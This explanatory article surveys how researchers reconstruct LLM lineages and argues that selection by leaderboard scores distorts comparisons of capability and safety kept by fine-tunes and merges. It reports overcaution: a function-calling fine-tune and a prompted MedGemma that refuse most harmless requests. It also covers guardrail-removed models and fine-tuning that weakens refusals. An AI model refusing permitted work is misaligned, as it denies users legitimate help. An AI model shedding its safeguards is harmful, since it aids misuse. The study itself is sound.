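Researchers can identify some models' unrecorded parents by comparing weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a child's weights stay close to its parent's. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) introduced MoTHer, a method that links models with similar weights and uses the distribution of those weights to judge which model came first. MoTHer reconstructed a graph of more than 500 models.

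In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) identify a model's parent by comparing small samples of weights, which they call fingerprints. They tested 15 models with known histories against eight possible base models. The method identified all 13 true parent-child pairs and made no false match among the other 107 pairs. The test was small, so finding all 13 is still compatible with a true success rate of about 80%.

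Bin Adil and Aamir also estimated the recipes of merges for which the makers had published the true recipe. For a DARE-TIES merge, the estimated parent shares were within 0.011 of the published values. If this accuracy holds more widely, the method would be very useful for reconstructing a history of successive merges like Marcoro14's. A parent's fingerprint could also still be used after the developer deleted the model, provided that somebody had recorded it beforehand.

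When the weights are unavailable, researchers can use a model's behaviour. PhyloLM builds a family tree from the similarity of models' answers, but it does not determine which model came first. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, get the direction from the probabilities that models assign to given answers. Fine-tuning on a task makes the right answers to its training examples more probable, and the model's children inherit most of that increase. A child should therefore differ from its true parent on only one task, the one used in the latest round of training. For each possible parent, the method calculates

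parent score = largest gain − the larger of (second-largest gain, largest loss)

A grandparent gets a low score because the model has improved on two tasks since then, and a sibling gets a low score because the model is worse at the sibling's task. The method then finds the tree with the highest total score.

Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 small model trees they had made. It found the right parent 74% of the time when they had the original training examples and 56% when they had only similar ones. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time in most of the trees. A simpler method, based on how often models' answers differed, was right 62% and 51% of the time, respectively. They specified the base model for both methods. Comparing weights found every link in every tree, but not which of the two linked models was the parent.

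A model's parent is harder to identify in real repositories than in the trees, which had seven or nine models, no merges and no missing ancestors. According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, developers upload duplicates, compressed copies, snapshots from a single training run and whole sets of variants with different settings to the Hub. The model with the most similar weights may then be a sibling instead of the parent. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes how someone could falsely claim credit for a model by presenting a close relative, such as its grandparent, as the parent.

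### A fairer sample

To estimate how much capability a typical derivative keeps, a researcher should sample by lineage and ignore rank, choosing several unrelated base models, reconstructing as much of each family as possible, and drawing a few derivatives at random from many different branches. The sample can include popular models as long as they are not overweighted. Suppose a family has 5,000 fine-tunes, and the researcher tests the 300 most popular and 100 of the rest, as Kahana and colleagues did. If the popular ones kept 95% of their parents' ability and the others 75%, the unweighted average would be 90%. But the 100 random models represent 4,700, and weighting them to reflect that lowers the average to 76%.

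Models that do not run belong in the results as a separate category. Dropping them makes inheritance look better than it is, while scoring them as zero can make working derivatives look worse. If 10% of derivatives are broken and the rest keep 95% of the parent model's capability, counting the broken ones as zero gives a mean of 85.5%, although a user with a working model would never see a loss that large. Reporting the share of broken models and the median for the working ones would show both how often derivatives break and how much capability the working ones typically lose.

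Researchers should test each derivative and its parent on the same tasks, using skills that played no part in choosing the models. For a merge, they should test every parent and decide in advance whether to compare the merge with the parents' average or with the best parent. When calculating the margin of error, they should resample whole families, so that 20 related models do not count as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

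Samples of public models exclude any that developers never published. Some developers upload sets of variants from their searches for good settings, and these would help because they include versions that nobody selected. A researcher could also train a batch of derivatives with randomly chosen settings and keep all of them. Comparing the whole batch with its five best scorers would show how much selection changes estimates of inherited capability.

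## How selection distorts comparisons of inherited safety

Companies train their chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Fine-tuning or merging can weaken this behaviour, and safety inheritance is the degree to which a derivative keeps it. If a developer picked a derivative for its leaderboard scores and nobody picked it for its refusals, the two results are not comparable. Such a derivative might match its parent on the leaderboard but refuse fewer harmful requests, and this would not show that safety is more fragile than capability.

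### A gap that selection can create

Suppose that fine-tuning harms capability and safety equally. Scores on every test fall by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points among variants, and changes on different tests are unrelated. A developer then keeps the 5% of variants that do best on one test. By the breeding formula, their average change on that test is −3 + 2.06 × 3 = +3.2 points, while on every other test it is still −3. The table shows the four possible results, all from these invented numbers:

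| | Test used in the selection | Test not used in the selection |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | +3.2 | −3.0 |
| Safety | +3.2 | −3.0 |

The two rows are the same because capability and safety are equally heritable in this example. Leaderboards like Hugging Face's rank models mostly on capability tests, and researchers measure safety with tests not used in the ranking. They therefore compare +3.2 for capability with −3.0 for safety, and selection alone makes safety look 6.2 points more fragile.

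Selection also exaggerates real differences. If safety fell by 5 points on average instead of 3, it would fall 2 points more than capability, but the usual comparison would show a gap of 8.2 points. The bias is smaller when capability and safety tend to change together. With a correlation of 0.3 and the original 3-point average loss, the selected variants would lose only 1.1 points of safety, and the false gap would shrink to 4.3.

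Selection does not make the chosen variants less safe than the rest in any of these cases, so a measured loss of safety is still a real loss. The error is in comparing that loss with changes in capability. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents software for finding and repairing lost safety, reports that its fine-tuned models refused less often than their parents. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on medicine, and it keeps its parent's score on a medical exam but refuses far fewer harmful requests. That would be a serious loss, but weak evidence that refusals are more fragile than abilities in general, because people who train a medical model teach it medicine and usually check that it has learned some. A fairer comparison would use an ability that the training ignored, such as French.

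### TruthfulQA as a safety test

TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, was the closest thing to a safety test in version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) note in *Safetywashing* that researchers often use it in experiments on truthfulness and deception. But a model could answer every question correctly and still help users commit crimes. TruthfulQA also counted towards the leaderboard average, so models were selected partly on their TruthfulQA scores, and those scores cannot show what happened to safety behaviour that nobody selected for.

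Leaked questions made TruthfulQA scores even less reliable, because a family of models can inherit the answers without inheriting the truthfulness. Suppose half of the test has leaked to a parent model, which gets all of that half right and 50% of the rest, scoring 75% overall. A model derived from it still gets the leaked half right but is less truthful and gets only 30% of the rest, scoring 65%. Truthfulness has fallen by 20 points, but the test score has fallen by only 10. The same effect could have hidden losses in families exposed to TruthfulQA prompts through UltraFeedback or Nectar.

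Even without a leak, TruthfulQA measures much the same thing as the other tests. Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models and 27 base models on 12 capability tests, including the leaderboard's other five. They combined these into one capability score, using the weighted sum on which the models differed most, which accounted for 71% of the variance among the chat models. They then checked how closely the models' ranks on various safety tests followed their ranks on this score. These are some of the correlations for chat models, where a higher test score always means safer behaviour:

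| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

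For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.815 between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. They call it "safetywashing" to present a gain in capability as progress in safety, and a high TruthfulQA score makes this easy.

A researcher who compared models on ETHICS or TruthfulQA would probably conclude that the most capable ones were safer, while one who tested for sycophancy would conclude the opposite. This pattern may not hold among derivatives of one parent, because the models in the study ranged from half a billion to well over a hundred billion parameters, and size may explain much of the correlation between capability and safety scores.

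### Safety after ordinary fine-tuning

Researchers have known since 2023 that harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the early work. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the chat version of Llama 2 7B on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average. Lyu and colleagues found that training the same Llama model on GSM8K also made it less safe. Because GSM8K was one of the leaderboard's tests, the same training run could have raised a model's rank and made it less safe.

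Fraser and colleagues ran their own version with small chat models from Meta and Mistral AI. They removed safety-related examples from two datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and fine-tuned each model separately on each dataset. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which control details such as the order of the training examples. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench and measured the share each one fulfilled. Fine-tuning substantially raised this share for both models on both datasets.

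The size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, so a researcher with only one run could have reported either figure.

Training itself did not seem to be the main cause of the lost safety. When Fraser and colleagues trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, it became only slightly less safe. The new content or style of the human-written answers evidently mattered more. If so, a derivative should keep more of its parent's safety when its training data resembles the answers the parent would have written.

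A larger experiment from the same institution, Canada's National Research Council, found much less damage. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models on five datasets, using four combinations of settings and making five passes through the data. The datasets included ARC and GSM8K, and they measured task accuracy as well as safety. On average, only the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, gave more harmful responses after fine-tuning than before. Both 8-billion-parameter models stayed about as safe, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model became safer.

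Harmful responses generally became more common during the first two passes and then declined. Accuracy was usually highest after the last pass, so a developer who chose a checkpoint by accuracy would often have got a safer model than one who stopped early. In the earlier experiment, however, further training left the models equally harmful or made them more harmful.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies measured safety. Fraser and colleagues counted fulfilled requests, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly used Llama Guard, a model from Meta that judges whether a response is harmful. If a model fulfils a request for hate speech with something nearly harmless, the first measure counts the response as unsafe, but the second may not. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both measures to the same fine-tuned models, the results did not agree.

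They also found that some models trained on ARC's multiple-choice questions answered safety questions with a single letter, and that Llama Guard labeled many of these harmless answers unsafe. Training a model for a leaderboard's answer format could therefore make it look less safe than it was.

### Published fine-tunes and their parents

Experiments like these show what can happen in training, but not how safe published models are. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 published medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, such as an instruction to ignore an emergency alarm. A judge model decided whether each response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

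The medical models broke them 3.4 percentage points less often on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. Seven of the 14 were safer than their counterparts. Whether a model was safer depended largely on who had made it. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion.

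Safety held on average in this study, but the parents had little of it to lose. The Llama models in the study, which include many of the parents, broke the principles in 81% of their responses on average. The 14 models also come from only six projects, so they provide less independent evidence than 14 unrelated models would. Nakao and Takemoto chose recognized medical models, so their results may not apply to a hobbyist's fine-tune.

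Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, looked at less prominent models and measured capability and safety on the same parent-child pairs. They began with about 2,700 derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face, filtered them by keyword, had a language model grade their documentation, and picked a varied group by hand from those with the best grades. The main comparison covers two families. The table gives the average change from the chat model at the head of each family, in points, with a plus sign for an improvement:

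| Measure | Llama 3.2 1B, 8 models | Qwen3 1.7B, 4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | −4.9 | +0.7 |
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks | −4.8 | −2.3 |
| Accepting harmless requests | +2.6 | −20.1 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | −9.5 | −9.2 |

In both families, general ability fell more than safety did, contrary to the usual account. One of the eight Llama models is the original base model, which is the chat model's parent rather than its child. Excluding it makes the contrast stronger, with average losses of 3.1 points for harmful requests, 0.6 for cyberattacks and 9.0 for general ability.

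The Qwen result for harmful requests depends on a single model. A fine-tune for calling software functions scored 18.5 points higher than its parent at refusing harmful requests, but 29.7 points lower at accepting harmless ones. It had apparently become more likely to refuse requests of any kind. The other three Qwen models lost an average of 5.2 points of safety.

Han and Takahashi picked models for their documentation and variety, not for their scores. If selection creates part of the usual gap between capability and safety, the gap should shrink in a sample like this. It reversed, with general ability falling more than safety. But 12 small models are too few to be conclusive, and some of the drop in general ability may reflect answer format, because a model trained only to write code or call functions may not answer MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard questions in the expected way. Losing 5 points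 on refusals may also matter more to users than losing 9 points on an exam.

### Merges that lose or regain safety

Merging a chat model with its own base model separates knowledge from safety unusually clearly, because the base model has most of the knowledge and little or none of the safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports such merges for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, with the base model's share varied in steps from 10% to 90%. As that share grew, scores on ToxiGen, which tests whether a model produces toxic text, fell towards the base model's level. Scores on WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for making weapons, barely changed, and stayed between 60% and 62% for the Qwen merges.

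These merges were not selected by leaderboard score, so their results are better evidence than most that a derivative can keep its parent's knowledge but lose its behavior. The results also fit Zaman and colleagues' finding that averaging models preserves what they share and weakens what only one of them has. But this explanation applies to merges in which one parent lacks the safety training, so a merge of two parents with similar safety training should keep much of that training's effect.

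A merge of a base model and a chat model could be more useful to a criminal than either parent. Base models are often poor at following instructions, and the merge might gain that ability from the chat model without keeping its refusals. This possibility weakens the study's argument that the base model sets a "safety floor", where a merge adds no new risk because anyone can already download the base model. The flat WMDP scores do not rule it out, because they measure a model's knowledge rather than its compliance with requests.

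Merging can also restore safety. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) added the weight changes from safety training to Llama 3 models specialized in medicine and finance. The merged models were substantially safer and lost little or nothing on tests of their specialities. The outcome evidently depends on the parent models. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* describes adding medical expertise without weakening safety guardrails as an open challenge for merging. Safety results for the parents therefore cannot replace safety tests of the merged model.

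### Rankings that reward fewer refusals

Some users want models that refuse less. They may write violent fiction, study extremism or dislike being lectured, while others want help with crimes. The *UGI Leaderboard* (Uncensored General Intelligence), by DontPlanToEnd, serves this demand. In November 2026 it was still running on Hugging Face, with about 2,200 likes and 699 community discussions.

Many researchers measure safety by refusals, so a ranking that rewards fewer refusals favors models with low safety scores. In the invented example, a developer who kept the 5% of variants with the lowest safety scores would see an average change of −3 − 6.2 = −9.2 points, about three times the loss from fine-tuning alone. A researcher who sampled models from the top of such a ranking would greatly overestimate how much fine-tuning normally reduces safety.

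*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used a keyword search in several languages, followed by sorting with GPT-5, and found 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face connected with the removal of safety guardrails. They included 3,471 original models, 547 merges and 8,164 compressed copies. That is about 0.4% of the more than 3 million public models on the Hub, so these models would hardly affect a random sample. They could dominate a sample chosen for relevance to safety, however, and two-thirds of them would be compressed copies. Because their makers wanted fewer refusals, a study of accidental losses should report them separately.

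Selection can also make safety look better than it is. Once developers choose or train models by their scores on a few public safety tests, those scores can rise for the same reasons as scores on GSM8K. For example, Han and Takahashi's repair method makes small changes to a model's weights that are meant to strengthen refusals, and it derives these changes from about 60% of the prompts in each benchmark. On the remaining 40%, the Llama models' safety score rose by about 8.5 points, from 4.9 points below their parent to 3.6 above. This gain on held-back prompts shows that the method did not just memorize its examples. But the prompts come from the same benchmarks, so, as Han and Takahashi acknowledge, the result does not show whether the gain carries over to different kinds of harmful request.

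A model can also score well on a safety test by refusing too much. Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 least safe models. The reminder lowered their average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%, but it raised the share of harmless instructions that the smaller MedGemma refused from 7.0% to 96.3%. A leaderboard that counted only refusals of harmful requests would rank such a model highly, although it would be useless in a hospital.

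### "Similarly safe" models in the EU's code

Comparisons between related models can also have legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out how providers can show that they meet these duties. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, so it does not normally cover a hobbyist's merge. The chapter could matter when one of these providers releases a derivative of a model it has already assessed.

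The code requires independent outside evaluations, but a provider can avoid them by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that this judgement rests partly on comparable benchmark performance. Providers also don't have to publish safety report summaries for models that count as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

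Benchmarks are a reasonable place to start, because repeating a full assessment for every small update would waste effort. But if a provider chose the new model from many candidates by their scores on the same benchmarks, its scores may match the old model's partly because of that selection. The comparison also depends on which benchmark is used. The merges of chat and base models would have looked almost identical to their parents on WMDP, even though their ToxiGen scores had fallen.

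A small test can also fail to detect a real loss. Suppose the assessed model refuses 87% of harmful requests, and each model answers a different set of 100. The standard error of the difference between them is then

√(2 × 0.87 × 0.13 / 100) = 0.048

or almost 5 points. A new model that refused 82% would seem comparable, although it complied with harmful requests almost 40% more often. A provider should therefore have to show that any loss is smaller than a limit set in advance, since a weak test can always fail to find a difference.

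Other parts of the code offer some protection. Samwald and colleagues let providers reuse earlier assessments only where these are "still appropriate", and require lighter evaluations throughout a model's life. Providers must also review their safety frameworks if they have reason to think that their safeguards have become much less effective. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) takes a stricter view of open-weight models, arguing that an evaluation applies only to the model tested and that each generation of derivatives drifts further from it. The medical models support this view, because they show that a derivative can be safer or less safe than its parent, and nobody could have predicted which from the parent alone.

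### What a fair comparison needs

To test whether safety is less heritable than capability, researchers should measure both on the same parent-child pairs, using tests not used to choose or train the children. In the table of invented numbers, this means comparing the two figures in the right-hand column. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) likewise recommends assessing whether safety survives each update, and doing so separately from assessing any gain in capability.

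The results need a common scale, because a point on a refusal test is not worth the same as a point on an exam. One option is to calculate the share kept, as for capability. For refusals, a natural zero is the rate at which the base model refused before any safety training:

share of safety kept = (child's refusal rate − base model's rate) / (parent's refusal rate − base model's rate)

Suppose a base model refuses 20% of harmful requests, the chat model made from it refuses 90%, and a medical fine-tune of the chat model refuses 55%. The fine-tune has kept (55 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 50% of its parent's safety. The researcher would also calculate how much the fine-tune kept of an ability its makers had ignored, then subtract the safety share from that share. Averaging the differences over many unrelated families, sampled by lineage, would show whether models keep more of their safety or of the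 ignored ability. If the parent refuses hardly more than the base model does, the share means little, and the researcher should exclude the pair under a rule fixed beforehand.

Refusal rates alone are not enough to compare safety, as the function-calling model and MedGemma showed. Evaluators should also test both models in each pair on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and read a sample of the answers themselves to catch judges that label nonsense as harmful. Using two judges would show whether the conclusion depends on the choice of judge.

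Finally, the researcher needs repeated runs. The Llama model's results on Dolly spanned 9 points over five seeds. If such results follow a bell curve, a range that wide suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. Two runs of the same recipe would then typically differ by 4 or 5 points, which is as large as the average loss of safety in the Llama family that Han and Takahashi studied. The spread on Dolly was the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues found, so most recipes should vary less. The average of five runs would have a standard deviation of only 1.7 points.

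Researchers can retest a published model but usually can't repeat its training, because developers seldom release everything needed to do so. Testing many derivatives from different developers averages out some of the variation between training runs, but takes considerable resources. It would take fewer resources to start with a few parent models, train twenty derivatives of each with randomly chosen settings, and test them all for both safety and capability before looking at any leaderboard score.
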